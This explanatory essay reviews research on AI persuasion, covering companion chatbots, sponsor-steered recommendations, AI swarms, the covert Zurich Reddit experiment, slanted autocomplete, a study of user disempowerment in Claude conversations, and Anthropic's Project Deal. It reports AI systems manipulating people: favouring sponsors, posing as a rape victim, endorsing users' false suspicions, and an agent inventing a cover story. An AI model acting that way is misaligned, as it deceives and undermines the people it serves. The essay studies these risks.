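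Companions can also do people good. In an earlier study by De Freitas and other colleagues, people talked with a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day over a week. The study found that companions can relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. Feeling heard also makes a companion harder to give up. When Replika removed erotic roleplay from its app, some users reacted with something like grief.

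A week of 15-minute sessions cannot show whether people become dependent, because the researchers set the amount of use. Comparing heavy and light users in ordinary life can also mislead, since lonely people may use companions more and would then look worse off even if the companions helped them. A better test would randomly assign people to have a companion or not for several months, let them use it as much as they liked, and measure their loneliness and contact with other people throughout. It should also compare companions that let people end a conversation freely with ones that try to keep them talking, because an average over all companions could hide a benefit from the first kind and harm from the second.

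### Advertising inside the conversation

Companies that run general-purpose chatbots now have a more direct reason to hold people's attention. Google extended advertising to the AI summaries in its desktop search in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI's adverts were earning about $100 million a year within six weeks. A company that relies on subscriptions mainly has to stop people from cancelling, and long conversations raise its computing costs. With adverts, a longer conversation can also bring in money, because the company can show more of them.

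The risk of manipulation is greater when the operator tells the model to favour a sponsor in its recommendations than when an advert is displayed beside an answer, since the advert need not affect the answer. In an experiment that *Just Ask for a Table* re-examines, Wu and colleagues gave 23 leading models a mild instruction to favour a sponsor. Most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

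Users could largely undo the steering by adding a short request to their question. In *Just Ask for a Table*, the most effective wording made sponsored recommendations 47 times rarer on average across ten open models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. The models could evidently give the better recommendation but had followed the operator instead. But users have to suspect bias before they think of adding such a request, and few do, judging by how rarely readers noticed bias in the bookshop experiment described at the start.

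The flight experiments tested what models recommend, not what people then buy. The bookshop experiment measured people's choices, and the persuasive chatbot sold sponsored books to nearly three times as many readers as the search page did. But a dull book wastes only an evening or two, and people might check a recommendation more carefully before paying double for a flight. They can also usually compare fares elsewhere.

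In both experiments, the steering came from a written instruction, which an auditor could in principle ask to see. A shop could instead train its chatbot by rewarding it for each sale. If 2% of customers buy whenever the chatbot tells them they deserve a treat, and the rest find the remark irritating, the simulations by Williams and colleagues suggest that the chatbot could learn to say it only to that 2%. The chatbot's instructions would not mention treats, so an auditor would have to look at what it said to those customers.

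## From one conversation to a population

A persuader that talks to one person at a time must talk to a great many people to sway an election or a market. An operator can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, and each extra conversation costs very little. But somebody still has to get people to start the conversation, and that has not become much cheaper.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran two survey experiments and a simulated campaign to compare the cost of persuading voters with chatbots and with ordinary campaign methods. They used the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance, because researchers pay participants to receive the message. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Chen and colleagues estimated that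 a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving of roughly a quarter to a half is substantial, but much smaller than the near-zero cost of generating text might suggest.

### Many accounts with one operator

An operator who can't afford to buy people's attention can post where they are already reading. Suppose that a single program runs forty accounts on a town's online forum. One account poses as a shopkeeper who worries about parking, another as a nurse who works nights. After a year of chatting about football and bin collections, the accounts start discussing a proposed tram line and come round to supporting it for different reasons.

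*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls such a system a malicious AI swarm. By this definition, its agents have lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight, and can operate on several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule. The repetition made posts look popular, but it also made the accounts easier to detect, because detection software looks for accounts that behave too much alike. A swarm can avoid this similarity by giving each persona its own slang and posting times.

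Apparent agreement can persuade people who would ignore any one of the posts. Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident that the tram is a good idea, and thinks a typical neighbour judges such things correctly 60% of the time. Each neighbour who supports the tram multiplies the odds that it is a good idea by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. After five supporters, the odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so she should be 88% confident. But this calculation holds only if the five made up their minds separately. If one operator runs all five accounts and would have backed the tram whatever its merits, she learns nothing from their support and should still be 50% confident.

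Schroeder and colleagues argue that people change their opinions more in response to what their peers seem to think than in response to evidence, so a false consensus could be very effective. They report no experiment in which a swarm achieved this, and they say the harms depend on factors such as how platforms rank posts and make money.

Documented influence operations look much less formidable. The Russian Internet Research Agency employed people to run fake Twitter accounts around the 2016 US election. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this as an example of the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. That seems only partly right, because writing posts faster does not help if they keep reaching the same small audience.

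The swarm in the scenario gets round this by joining existing communities, so its success would depend more on being accepted there than on how much it wrote.

The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, another documented case, duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains that hardly anyone visits. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the articles are meant mainly for software that collects training text for language models, so that later models will repeat their claims. The existence of these sites does not show how many people the claims eventually reach.

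Much of the rest is projection, including agents that run thousands of experiments an hour on voters and agents that drive a journalist out of public life with abuse that seems to come from unconnected strangers. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a paper from October 2026, finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale. It distinguishes swarms from propagandists who use AI to help them write and from centrally managed networks of fake personas.

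Such cruder operations exist, but they mostly fail to find an audience. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli points to OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Two years after that report, the analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* (2026).

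### The covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView

One undisclosed operation did find an audience. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly answered 1,061 posts on r/ChangeMyView with comments written by language models. On this Reddit forum, which has almost four million users, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies they find convincing.

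Their unpublished summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system worked. The system skipped posts that needed knowledge of recent events and randomly assigned the others to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies drew only on the post. For personalised replies, another model first read up to 100 of the poster's past posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. "Community aligned" replies came from a model the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament. The winning reply appeared under one of the team's accounts after a delay of at least ten minutes, once a researcher had checked it for harmful content.

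Those checks let AI accounts use invented identities. The CMV Mod Team told users in *META* (2025) that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

The personalised replies earned deltas 18.0% of the time, the generic ones 16.8% and the community-aligned ones 9.0%, compared with 2.7% for human comments. Even the generic replies did better than about 98% of the forum's regular users. Personal data again made little difference, and training a model to imitate successful comments seems to have made it less persuasive.

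The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers disclosed it in March 2025. They told the forum's users about it the following month and condemned it. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission. No user had agreed to take part or to have a model infer their ethnicity from their old posts. The university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on people's values, but according to the moderators, the team switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

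Ben Lee, Reddit's top lawyer, condemned the project on moral and legal grounds, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny, but it judged the risks minimal and the insights too important to suppress. The researchers said in their defence that disclosure would have made the study impossible.

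The moderators replied that OpenAI had done similar research on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone. That method is far more ethical, but it measures how persuasive other people find an argument, not whether the argument changes the mind of the person who wrote the post. The covert study measured those changes of mind in people who were neither paid nor aware they were being studied, so it is hard to ignore.

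Its numbers may be inflated, because the team discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts that had since been deleted, and unpersuaded authors may have been more likely to delete theirs. But if the three groups were about equal in size, the remaining posts produced around 70 deltas. Spread over all 1,061 posts, that is 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate, so deletions alone can't explain the result.

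The comparison with people is the weaker part. No human persuader was randomly assigned to the same posts, and the system may have had easier ones because it skipped recent events. Most forum users also don't write 16 drafts or invent a traumatic past, so the study can't separate skill in arguing from willingness to lie about who is speaking. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, considers the lying a reason to take the result more seriously, since real malicious persuaders would lie too. That is a reasonable point about the danger, but the comparison with honest people is still unfair.

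We also can't learn much about reach from the experiment, because everyone who posts on r/ChangeMyView has asked strangers for counterarguments and promised to consider them, and very few places on the internet work like that. Without peer review or published data, outsiders have to take the figures on trust. The most useful finding may be that for four months no user of the forum publicly suspected the comments were written by AI.

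### How far the average moves

A rough estimate of a campaign's effect on public opinion needs only one multiplication:

Average shift = share of people reached × effect on each of them

In the contest with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect of 12.9 points at first and 1.9 points five to ten months later. If 2% of a population has one such conversation, the average opinion moves by 0.02 × 12.9 = 0.26 points at first and 0.02 × 1.9 = 0.04 points later.

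The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table's one-month figure assumes that 40% of the effect remains, which is close to what *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports.

| Conversations | When measured | Effect on each person (points) | Average shift if 2% take part | Average shift if 20% take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | At once | 12.9 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
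| One | After a month | 5.2 | 0.10 | 1.03 |
| One | After five to ten months | 1.9 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| One every month | Just after the latest | 21.5 | 0.43 | 4.30 |

If every conversation adds another 12.9 points and 40% of the accumulated effect survives each month, as in the last row, the effect builds up towards 12.9 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 21.5 points. This is probably too high, because a second conversation would repeat some of the arguments of the first. Also, in the quiz experiment described earlier, people became harder to mislead once they had caught the chatbot arguing for a wrong answer. No experiment has yet measured how the effects of repeated political conversations add up.

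Talking to people every month instead of once raises the population average by about two-thirds, while reaching 20% of the population instead of 2% multiplies it by ten. But once a campaign has talked to the people who are easiest to reach, getting a conversation with the next 18% may be much harder than getting a second one with the first 2%.

All these figures also leave out the effect of anyone arguing back. If the other side reaches as many people with an equally good chatbot, the average change will be roughly zero, although individuals may change a lot.

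Suppose 2,000 of a district's 100,000 voters talk to the chatbot. At the American rate that David Rand gave in the Vanguard report, one in 25 of them, or 80 people, would switch. Each switch from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so the campaign would gain at most 160 votes on its rival, or 0.16% of the total. At the rate of one in ten that Rand gave for Canada and Poland, it would gain up to 400. Few elections are that close, but a campaign can choose to spend its money on the ones that are.

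### What the 2026 midterms showed

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave campaigns a chance to use these tools on real voters, but most of the money went on advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, counts adverts made or altered with AI. *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) reports that the project had found $19.7 million of spending on them by late May. The total was just under $80 million, for 164 adverts, by early September, and had passed $187 million, for close to 300, by the last weekend before the vote. The project's co-director, Erika Fowler, put the 2024 figure at about $50,000, according to CNA.

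More than 90% of the $187 million supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to Connecticut Public's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. In Michigan, Mike Rogers showed his opponent Abdul El-Sayed riding inside a Trojan horse labelled "definitely not communism", and El-Sayed won. In Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign released a video of James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon, and Talarico won too. A Dallas voter remembered thinking such adverts were clearly fake, but couldn't remember what any of them were about.

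Election results can't establish that AI adverts don't work. Campaigns did not choose at random where to run them, the Republicans faced a bad year anyway, and nobody knows how these candidates would have done with ordinary adverts. The count of AI adverts also over-represents clumsy ones. The Wesleyan Media Project finds AI adverts through disclaimers, news reports and its own staff's suspicions, so it would miss an advert that used AI so well that nobody noticed. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) acknowledges that the project misses some. In September, 69% of the adverts it had found carried no disclaimer.

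Even a perfect study of these adverts would provide little evidence about AI persuasion in conversation. An advert with AI-generated pictures is still half a minute of video with perhaps one or two claims. It can't answer an objection or make thirty more claims when the first few fail. The advantage measured in the laboratory comes largely from doing both with someone who keeps reading.

Some campaigns have tried using AI to converse with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that text voters, record what they care about and sometimes try to change their minds. They hold thousands of conversations in a day. Ace Parsi, a Democrat in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia, used such a chatbot. He told CBS that he was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel heard.

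Tadepalli, citing the same report, writes that in one campaign only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. The reply rate is close to the 2% assumed above. If everyone who replied had been moved by the full 12.9 points, the average among targeted voters would have shifted by 0.22 points. If only those who stayed for an hour or more had been moved that much, the average would have shifted by 0.02 to 0.04 points. The people who reply to a campaign's text messages are also likely to support it already, whereas the largest effects in the experiments were on opponents.

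### Whether the advantage has left the laboratory

Several writers concluded in the autumn of 2026 that AI's advantage over human persuaders had not given it much influence in the world. Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention, because a message has to compete with everything else on their phones. A year earlier, he wrote in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that people avoid or discount sources they distrust, as they already do with politicians and newspapers. He was more worried that governments and the media would lose people's trust by using AI carelessly.

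Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, rates current systems somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. This is compatible with AI's win over champion debaters because Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and shaping the preferences of large groups. A system can be better than any debater in a 14-minute chat and still be poor at these. Linch also gives more weight to the apparent lack of effects in the world than to the experiments, and admits moderate uncertainty.

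Tadepalli makes the boldest claim, that persuasion in studies does not translate at all into persuasion in the real world. Besides the failed adverts, the unanswered texts and the ineffective foreign operations, he cites the polls. If AI messages had changed many minds, he argues, the side that used them most should have done better than its polls predicted. The Republicans did most of the AI advertising, but the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

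The polling argument does not rule out a small effect. By the calculation above, a campaign that held persuasive conversations with 2% of voters would move average opinion by about a quarter of a point. A polling error of four points in either direction would hide an effect that small. The polls do count against the idea that AI swung the election by several points, but the experiments never implied a swing that large. The 1.7% reply rate is much better evidence for the sceptics, because it measures whether people reply at all, which the laboratory experiments leave out.

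There are other reasons not to treat the missing evidence as proof. Investigators mostly find influence operations that are careless or conspicuous, and a successful one would try to avoid being either. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian, quoted by CNA, warns that some attempts may come to light much later and that people who were targeted have reasons to keep quiet. In the Zurich experiment, AI accounts argued on a large forum for months without users objecting. But hidden success could be used to explain any lack of evidence, so the argument should count for less with each election that passes without anyone uncovering an operation that worked.

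The tools are also new to the people using them. Spending on AI adverts rose from almost nothing to $187 million in one election cycle, and campaigns were still experimenting with conversational texts in the last weeks before the vote. Campaigns may get better at using these texts, although practice will improve their messages more than their reply rates.

### Chatbots that people already use

A campaign has to compete for people's attention, but the company behind a popular chatbot already has it. Its users start the conversations themselves, some several times a day. If the chatbot quietly favoured one side, it could reach them without first getting them to answer a text message.

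Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared hidden and open AI persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

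The chatbot could persuade people when they were discussing the policy, but a chatbot has few chances to do this if it must wait for the subject to come up. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force their users into persuasive conversations. This is the most direct evidence so far on hidden political persuasion in everyday use, and it supports the sceptics.

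An effect too weak to matter to any one user could still matter across a population. If half of people used the slanted chatbot and each user moved by 1 percentage point, support for the policy would change by 0.5 points overall. If 2% had the open conversation and moved by 21 points, support would change by 0.42 points. The slanted chatbot could therefore match a fairly successful campaign of open persuasion. It is uncertain whether it would, because an effect of 0.034 standard deviations is hard to tell from no effect with roughly a thousand people in each group.

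People may also raise political subjects more often when they have to vote on them. Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026) describes voters turning to chatbots before the midterms, especially in places such as California, which had 14 ballot propositions. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a proposition wants an answer, may have no opinion yet, and will vote within weeks, before much of the chatbot's effect on their opinion has faded. An experiment that slanted the answers for a random group of voters would measure the risk far better than anything done so far, but running it during a real election would raise the same objections that the Zurich team faced.

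## Handing decisions to AI assistants and agents

A tenant learns that her rent will rise by £90 a month and asks an AI assistant what she can do. It lists three options: pay, negotiate or move out. She asks which is best, and it recommends negotiating. It drafts an email to the landlord, and she sends it. After the landlord's second reply, she tells the assistant to settle the matter itself, and it accepts an increase of £60 a month.

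In this invented example, the assistant never argued with the tenant or tried to change her mind. But she didn't consider challenging the increase at a tribunal, because that wasn't on the list. She gave the landlord reasons she hadn't thought of herself, and she didn't decide when to stop bargaining. All of this could have happened without anyone intending it. By the end, the assistant was working as an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as giving answers.

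### Writing with a slanted autocomplete

Even an assistant that only suggests the next few words can affect what the writer thinks. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 autocomplete tool that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Without telling the participants, the researchers had instructed the model to argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

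People who wrote with the favourable model were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical model had a similar effect in the opposite direction. Those who used a model wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% whole from it. Yet in a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable model said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Only 30% of users recognised that the model's suggestions were unbalanced when they contradicted the user's own view, and only 10% did when they matched it.

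Most of the same team has since repeated the experiment with newer models. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two studies with 2,582 participants, published together in *Science Advances*. In the first, suggestions from GPT-3.5 favoured standardised testing in education. On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to that position than people who wrote alone. Reading a list of the model's arguments before writing had a weaker effect.

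In the second study, the researchers measured people's opinions weeks in advance. Participants then wrote with a slanted GPT-4 about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their views moved towards the model's position, while the control group's did not. Warning people about the bias beforehand made no difference. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who received suggestions found them reasonable and balanced.

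About 30% of those who used the tool in the first study accepted none of its suggestions, but their views shifted too. The makeup of this group can't easily explain the shift, because people who reject every suggestion probably tend to disagree with the model, which should have made them look less influenced. A bigger limitation is that the researchers deliberately slanted the models strongly and measured only short-term effects. The new studies are also not an independent check, since four of the five researchers from 2023 worked on them.

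Interviews suggest why writing with a model's suggestions might influence people more than reading its arguments. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues showed 19 people a replay of the writing session they had just finished and asked what they had been thinking. The model's suggestions often arrived before the writer had worked out what to say next. The writer then judged the suggestion instead of searching for an idea, and often built on it.

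Records of 1,291 sessions fit this account. When the model suggested a topic, that topic was much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even in the parts people had written themselves. This may be partly because the writer's topics shaped the suggestions, since the model continues what the writer has already typed. The people interviewed felt in full control because they could delete anything they disliked, but deleting a sentence does not bring back the idea they would have had without it.

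### Approving a finished draft

Chatbots often write the whole text and leave the person to approve it. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) studied how carefully people check such text. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinion on three political proposals, first as a rating from 0 to 100, then as bullet points, then as a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek wrote a new paragraph from one of these three versions, and the participant edited it until it reflected their opinion.

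Writers changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. They had already written their own paragraph, so they didn't choose the AI's to save effort. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI's paragraph, they said it expressed their opinion better.

Other people then rated both versions without knowing which was which. The AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. These distortions were smaller but still clear when the model only improved or rewrote the person's own paragraph. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make their views seem more extreme.

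In a follow-up, Röttger and colleagues warned some writers about these distortions, but the warning didn't change how often they edited the text or which version they preferred. The researchers conclude that ignorance of the risk is unlikely to explain the writers' behaviour. But a general warning doesn't help a writer see whether a particular paragraph overstates her view, and she can't easily read it as a stranger would. Writers may also think the clearer prose is worth some distortion. When the researchers trained reward models to reduce the unwanted distortions, people accepted the resulting text less often.

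Organisations often treat a person's final approval as a safeguard. If other users behave like these writers, they will approve most AI drafts unchanged.

### What people hand over in private

People also ask chatbots what to believe, whom to blame and what to do, usually without researchers observing them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined this behaviour in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models classified the conversations and summarised the patterns so that the researchers did not have to read people's private messages.

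Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest.

| What the assistant may distort | In the forest example | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
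|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The person comes to think the forest is degraded scrubland | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The person knows the facts but is pressured into putting the economy first | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The person wants to save the forest but has the assistant write a public comment that misstates this | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The study mostly measures potential because a transcript rarely shows what someone values. Similarly, whether relying on a doctor harms a patient depends on what the doctor does. The last column includes cases of only moderate potential, so it can't be read as a share of the severe cases.

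These percentages are small, but a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software, which made up around 40% of all use.

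Claude more often endorsed suspicions users already had, such as that colleagues or government agencies were following them, which is a form of sycophancy. It seldom invented the false beliefs itself. In other conversations, it wrote a user's romantic messages word for word over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Some users immediately regretted sending messages Claude had written, and one reaction was "It wasn't me."

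Sharma and colleagues also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. Ratings were above average even where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, because someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy thinks the chatbot has helped. Ratings were well below average where users had acted or judged against their own values, which is unsurprising because regret, such as wishing they hadn't sent a message, was one of the signs used to identify these cases.

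Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New models may have contributed, but users may also have begun to confide more, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### What the classifier can miss

In tests, over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. That is accurate enough to find patterns but coarse for counting rare events. The classifier found severe potential to distort beliefs in 76 of every 100,000 conversations. If it wrongly flagged just 38 harmless conversations in every 100,000, half of that count would be false alarms. It also made some odd mistakes, such as flagging conversations for treating the AI as a master when the user had ordered the AI to act as a servant.

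The study probably missed some cases too. An initial filter for irrelevant conversations also removed about a tenth of the relevant ones. The classifier assessed each conversation separately, so it would miss someone who asked for a little more guidance every week for a year. It could detect regret only if the user came back to the same chat and expressed it. Sharma and colleagues therefore consider their figures for actual disempowerment a likely minimum. The figures cover only Claude and its users, and other chatbots may do better or worse.

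### A market run by agents

Besides drafting and advising, an agent can commit its user to a deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long experiment in which agents did this for 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. After the interviews, the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the office messaging system without consulting anyone.

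Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants learned only after completing a survey which one of the all-Opus markets was real. In that market, agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in and exchanged the goods.

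| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.1 more | Yes |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 7 percentage points higher | No |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.2 higher | No |
| Fairness of a deal (1 to 7, with 4 as balanced) | 4.05 compared with 4.06 | No |

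The average price was about $20, so the stronger model was worth roughly an eighth of the price to a buyer or seller. Individual gaps could be much larger. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

Users' instructions made less difference to results than the model did. People who told their agent to bargain aggressively did not get detectably better prices, once Anthropic adjusted for sellers' higher initial asking prices. Claude did follow instructions about style. When one participant asked it to talk like a down-on-his-luck cowboy, it did so throughout.

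The similar fairness ratings are not that surprising, because a price can be fair without being the best available. Someone whose agent sells a broken bike for $38 has no reason to think the sale unfair unless they know that another agent could have got $65. The survey participants did see their results from all four markets, so they could compare. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. This sample is too small to show that users never notice a weaker agent, and the evidence for the price gap is stronger.

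If people don't notice when an agent gets them a bad deal, they lose one of a customer's main protections, which is to go elsewhere. Someone whose agent loses them $2.50 on every purchase could use it for years and be satisfied.

The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded cheap belongings with colleagues, using money from their employer. Some asked their agents to be nice. Anthropic acknowledges that agents working for companies would face very different incentives. Both models came from the same developer, and nobody lost money by being represented by Haiku because the real market used only Opus. The experiment shows that a stronger agent can gain a measurable advantage in a friendly market, but not how large that advantage would be in negotiations over rent or wages.

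The agents also made mistakes that any user would have caught. One bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another was arranging for a colleague to spend a day with an employee's dog and made up a story about having just moved house.

### When delegation helps and when it harms

Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, for example, is not disempowered, because they still know where they are and can still choose where to go. Sharma and colleagues also do not consider it harmful in itself to defer to somebody else, as children do when they follow their parents' guidance.

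This definition concerns how well someone fares in a particular situation, not whether they could manage without the assistant. A person whose agent has always bargained well may gradually lose any sense of what things cost. She is not yet worse off, but if the company replaces the model with a cheaper one, she may neither notice nor be able to take over. Delegation is therefore safer when people choose the aim themselves, can recognise a bad result, and can take the decision back without great cost. Letting an agent spend $3 on ping-pong balls, as one did in Project Deal, easily meets these conditions. Letting a chatbot write and time every message to a new partner may not, because it is hard to tell how the partner would have responded to the person's own words. (If whole institutions delegate in this way, a society may lose control too, which is a separate problem.)

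Some evidence suggests that working with AI can impair people's own judgement. In an experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and their own judgements became more biased. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which people classified images of tissue samples, first with AI recommendations that were wrong for one kind of sample, then alone. An earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute had found that people kept repeating such an AI's mistakes after the AI was gone. The newer paper reports that warning people about AI error reduced this, although the warnings in the autocomplete study did not work. One possible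 reason is that people can check a recommendation against the sample, but have nothing similar to check an opinion against.

Both experiments used artificial tasks, so they show people picking up an AI's errors but don't test whether people lose skills built up over years. Bhat and colleagues also cite a study by Kosmyna and colleagues, who found weaker neural connectivity in people writing with a language model than in those writing without one. This may only mean that writing with help takes less effort. A better test of skill loss would randomly assign experienced people to work with or without an assistant for several months, then compare how well both groups perform without one.

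Assistants can also let people do things they would otherwise have given up on. In Project Deal, some people got rid of things they had been meaning to sell, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such an agent. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, AI help made the most difference to people who came across badly in their own writing. Those whose own paragraphs sounded unconfident gained about 18 points in perceived confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than 3. That could help someone who has a good case but writes poorly get a hearing from a landlord or an employer.

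The benefits of personal advice are less clear. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI, neither of which found lasting benefits for wellbeing. In one, Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed the advice but felt no better for it. But useful advice may not improve wellbeing. Good advice about a rent increase, for example, might save a tenant £30 a month without making her noticeably happier.

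## How a society could lose control of its own decisions

A society controls its own decisions as long as its members' combined wishes largely determine what its government, companies and other institutions do. Persuasive AI could weaken that control in three ways. It could concentrate influence among the few who own or can afford the best systems. It could help to replace people in so many roles that institutions no longer need to listen to them. Or an AI system could pursue its own aims by persuading people to act for it. AI persuasion has had little visible effect on the world so far, so these arguments are about the future, and each has at least one premise open to doubt.

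### Concentration of persuasive power

Hackenburg and colleagues worry that AI able to out-persuade experts could strengthen actors who are already powerful. Their concern can be put as an argument in four steps:

1. Contests of persuasion decide many elections, laws, investments and donations.
2. The side with the more persuasive AI tends to win such contests.
3. A few actors can get better persuaders than their rivals, or can control what everyone's persuaders will argue for.
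4. Those few will therefore decide more and more of the outcomes.

The third premise is the weakest, at least where it concerns buyers. Judging by the experiments on model size and training described earlier, a rich campaign can't buy much better arguments than a poor campaign can.

Money buys reach. Suppose a campaign has $1 million, a residents' group has $10,000, and persuading one voter costs $100 by traditional methods. The campaign can persuade 10,000 voters and the group 100. If chatbots halve the cost for both, those numbers rise to 20,000 and 200. The group has doubled its influence, but the campaign still persuades a hundred times as many voters.

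The risk that AI suppliers could sway public decisions is harder to dismiss. Suppose both sides in a dispute over a tram line use the same company's chatbot at the same price. The chatbot writes a forceful argument when asked to support the line, but only a cautious summary of both sides when asked to oppose it. The line's supporters then get more persuasive help, even though both sides have equal access. The opponents could switch to another company's model or download an open one, so a supplier's power depends on how much competition it faces and whether users notice the slant. Competition would help least where suppliers share the same interests, as they may on AI regulation.

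Rules also affect who gains from persuasive AI. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, expect money to matter most if companies sell it openly, and technical expertise to matter more if regulation keeps it off the market. A ban that covers only commercial users may shift persuasive power to states and criminals.

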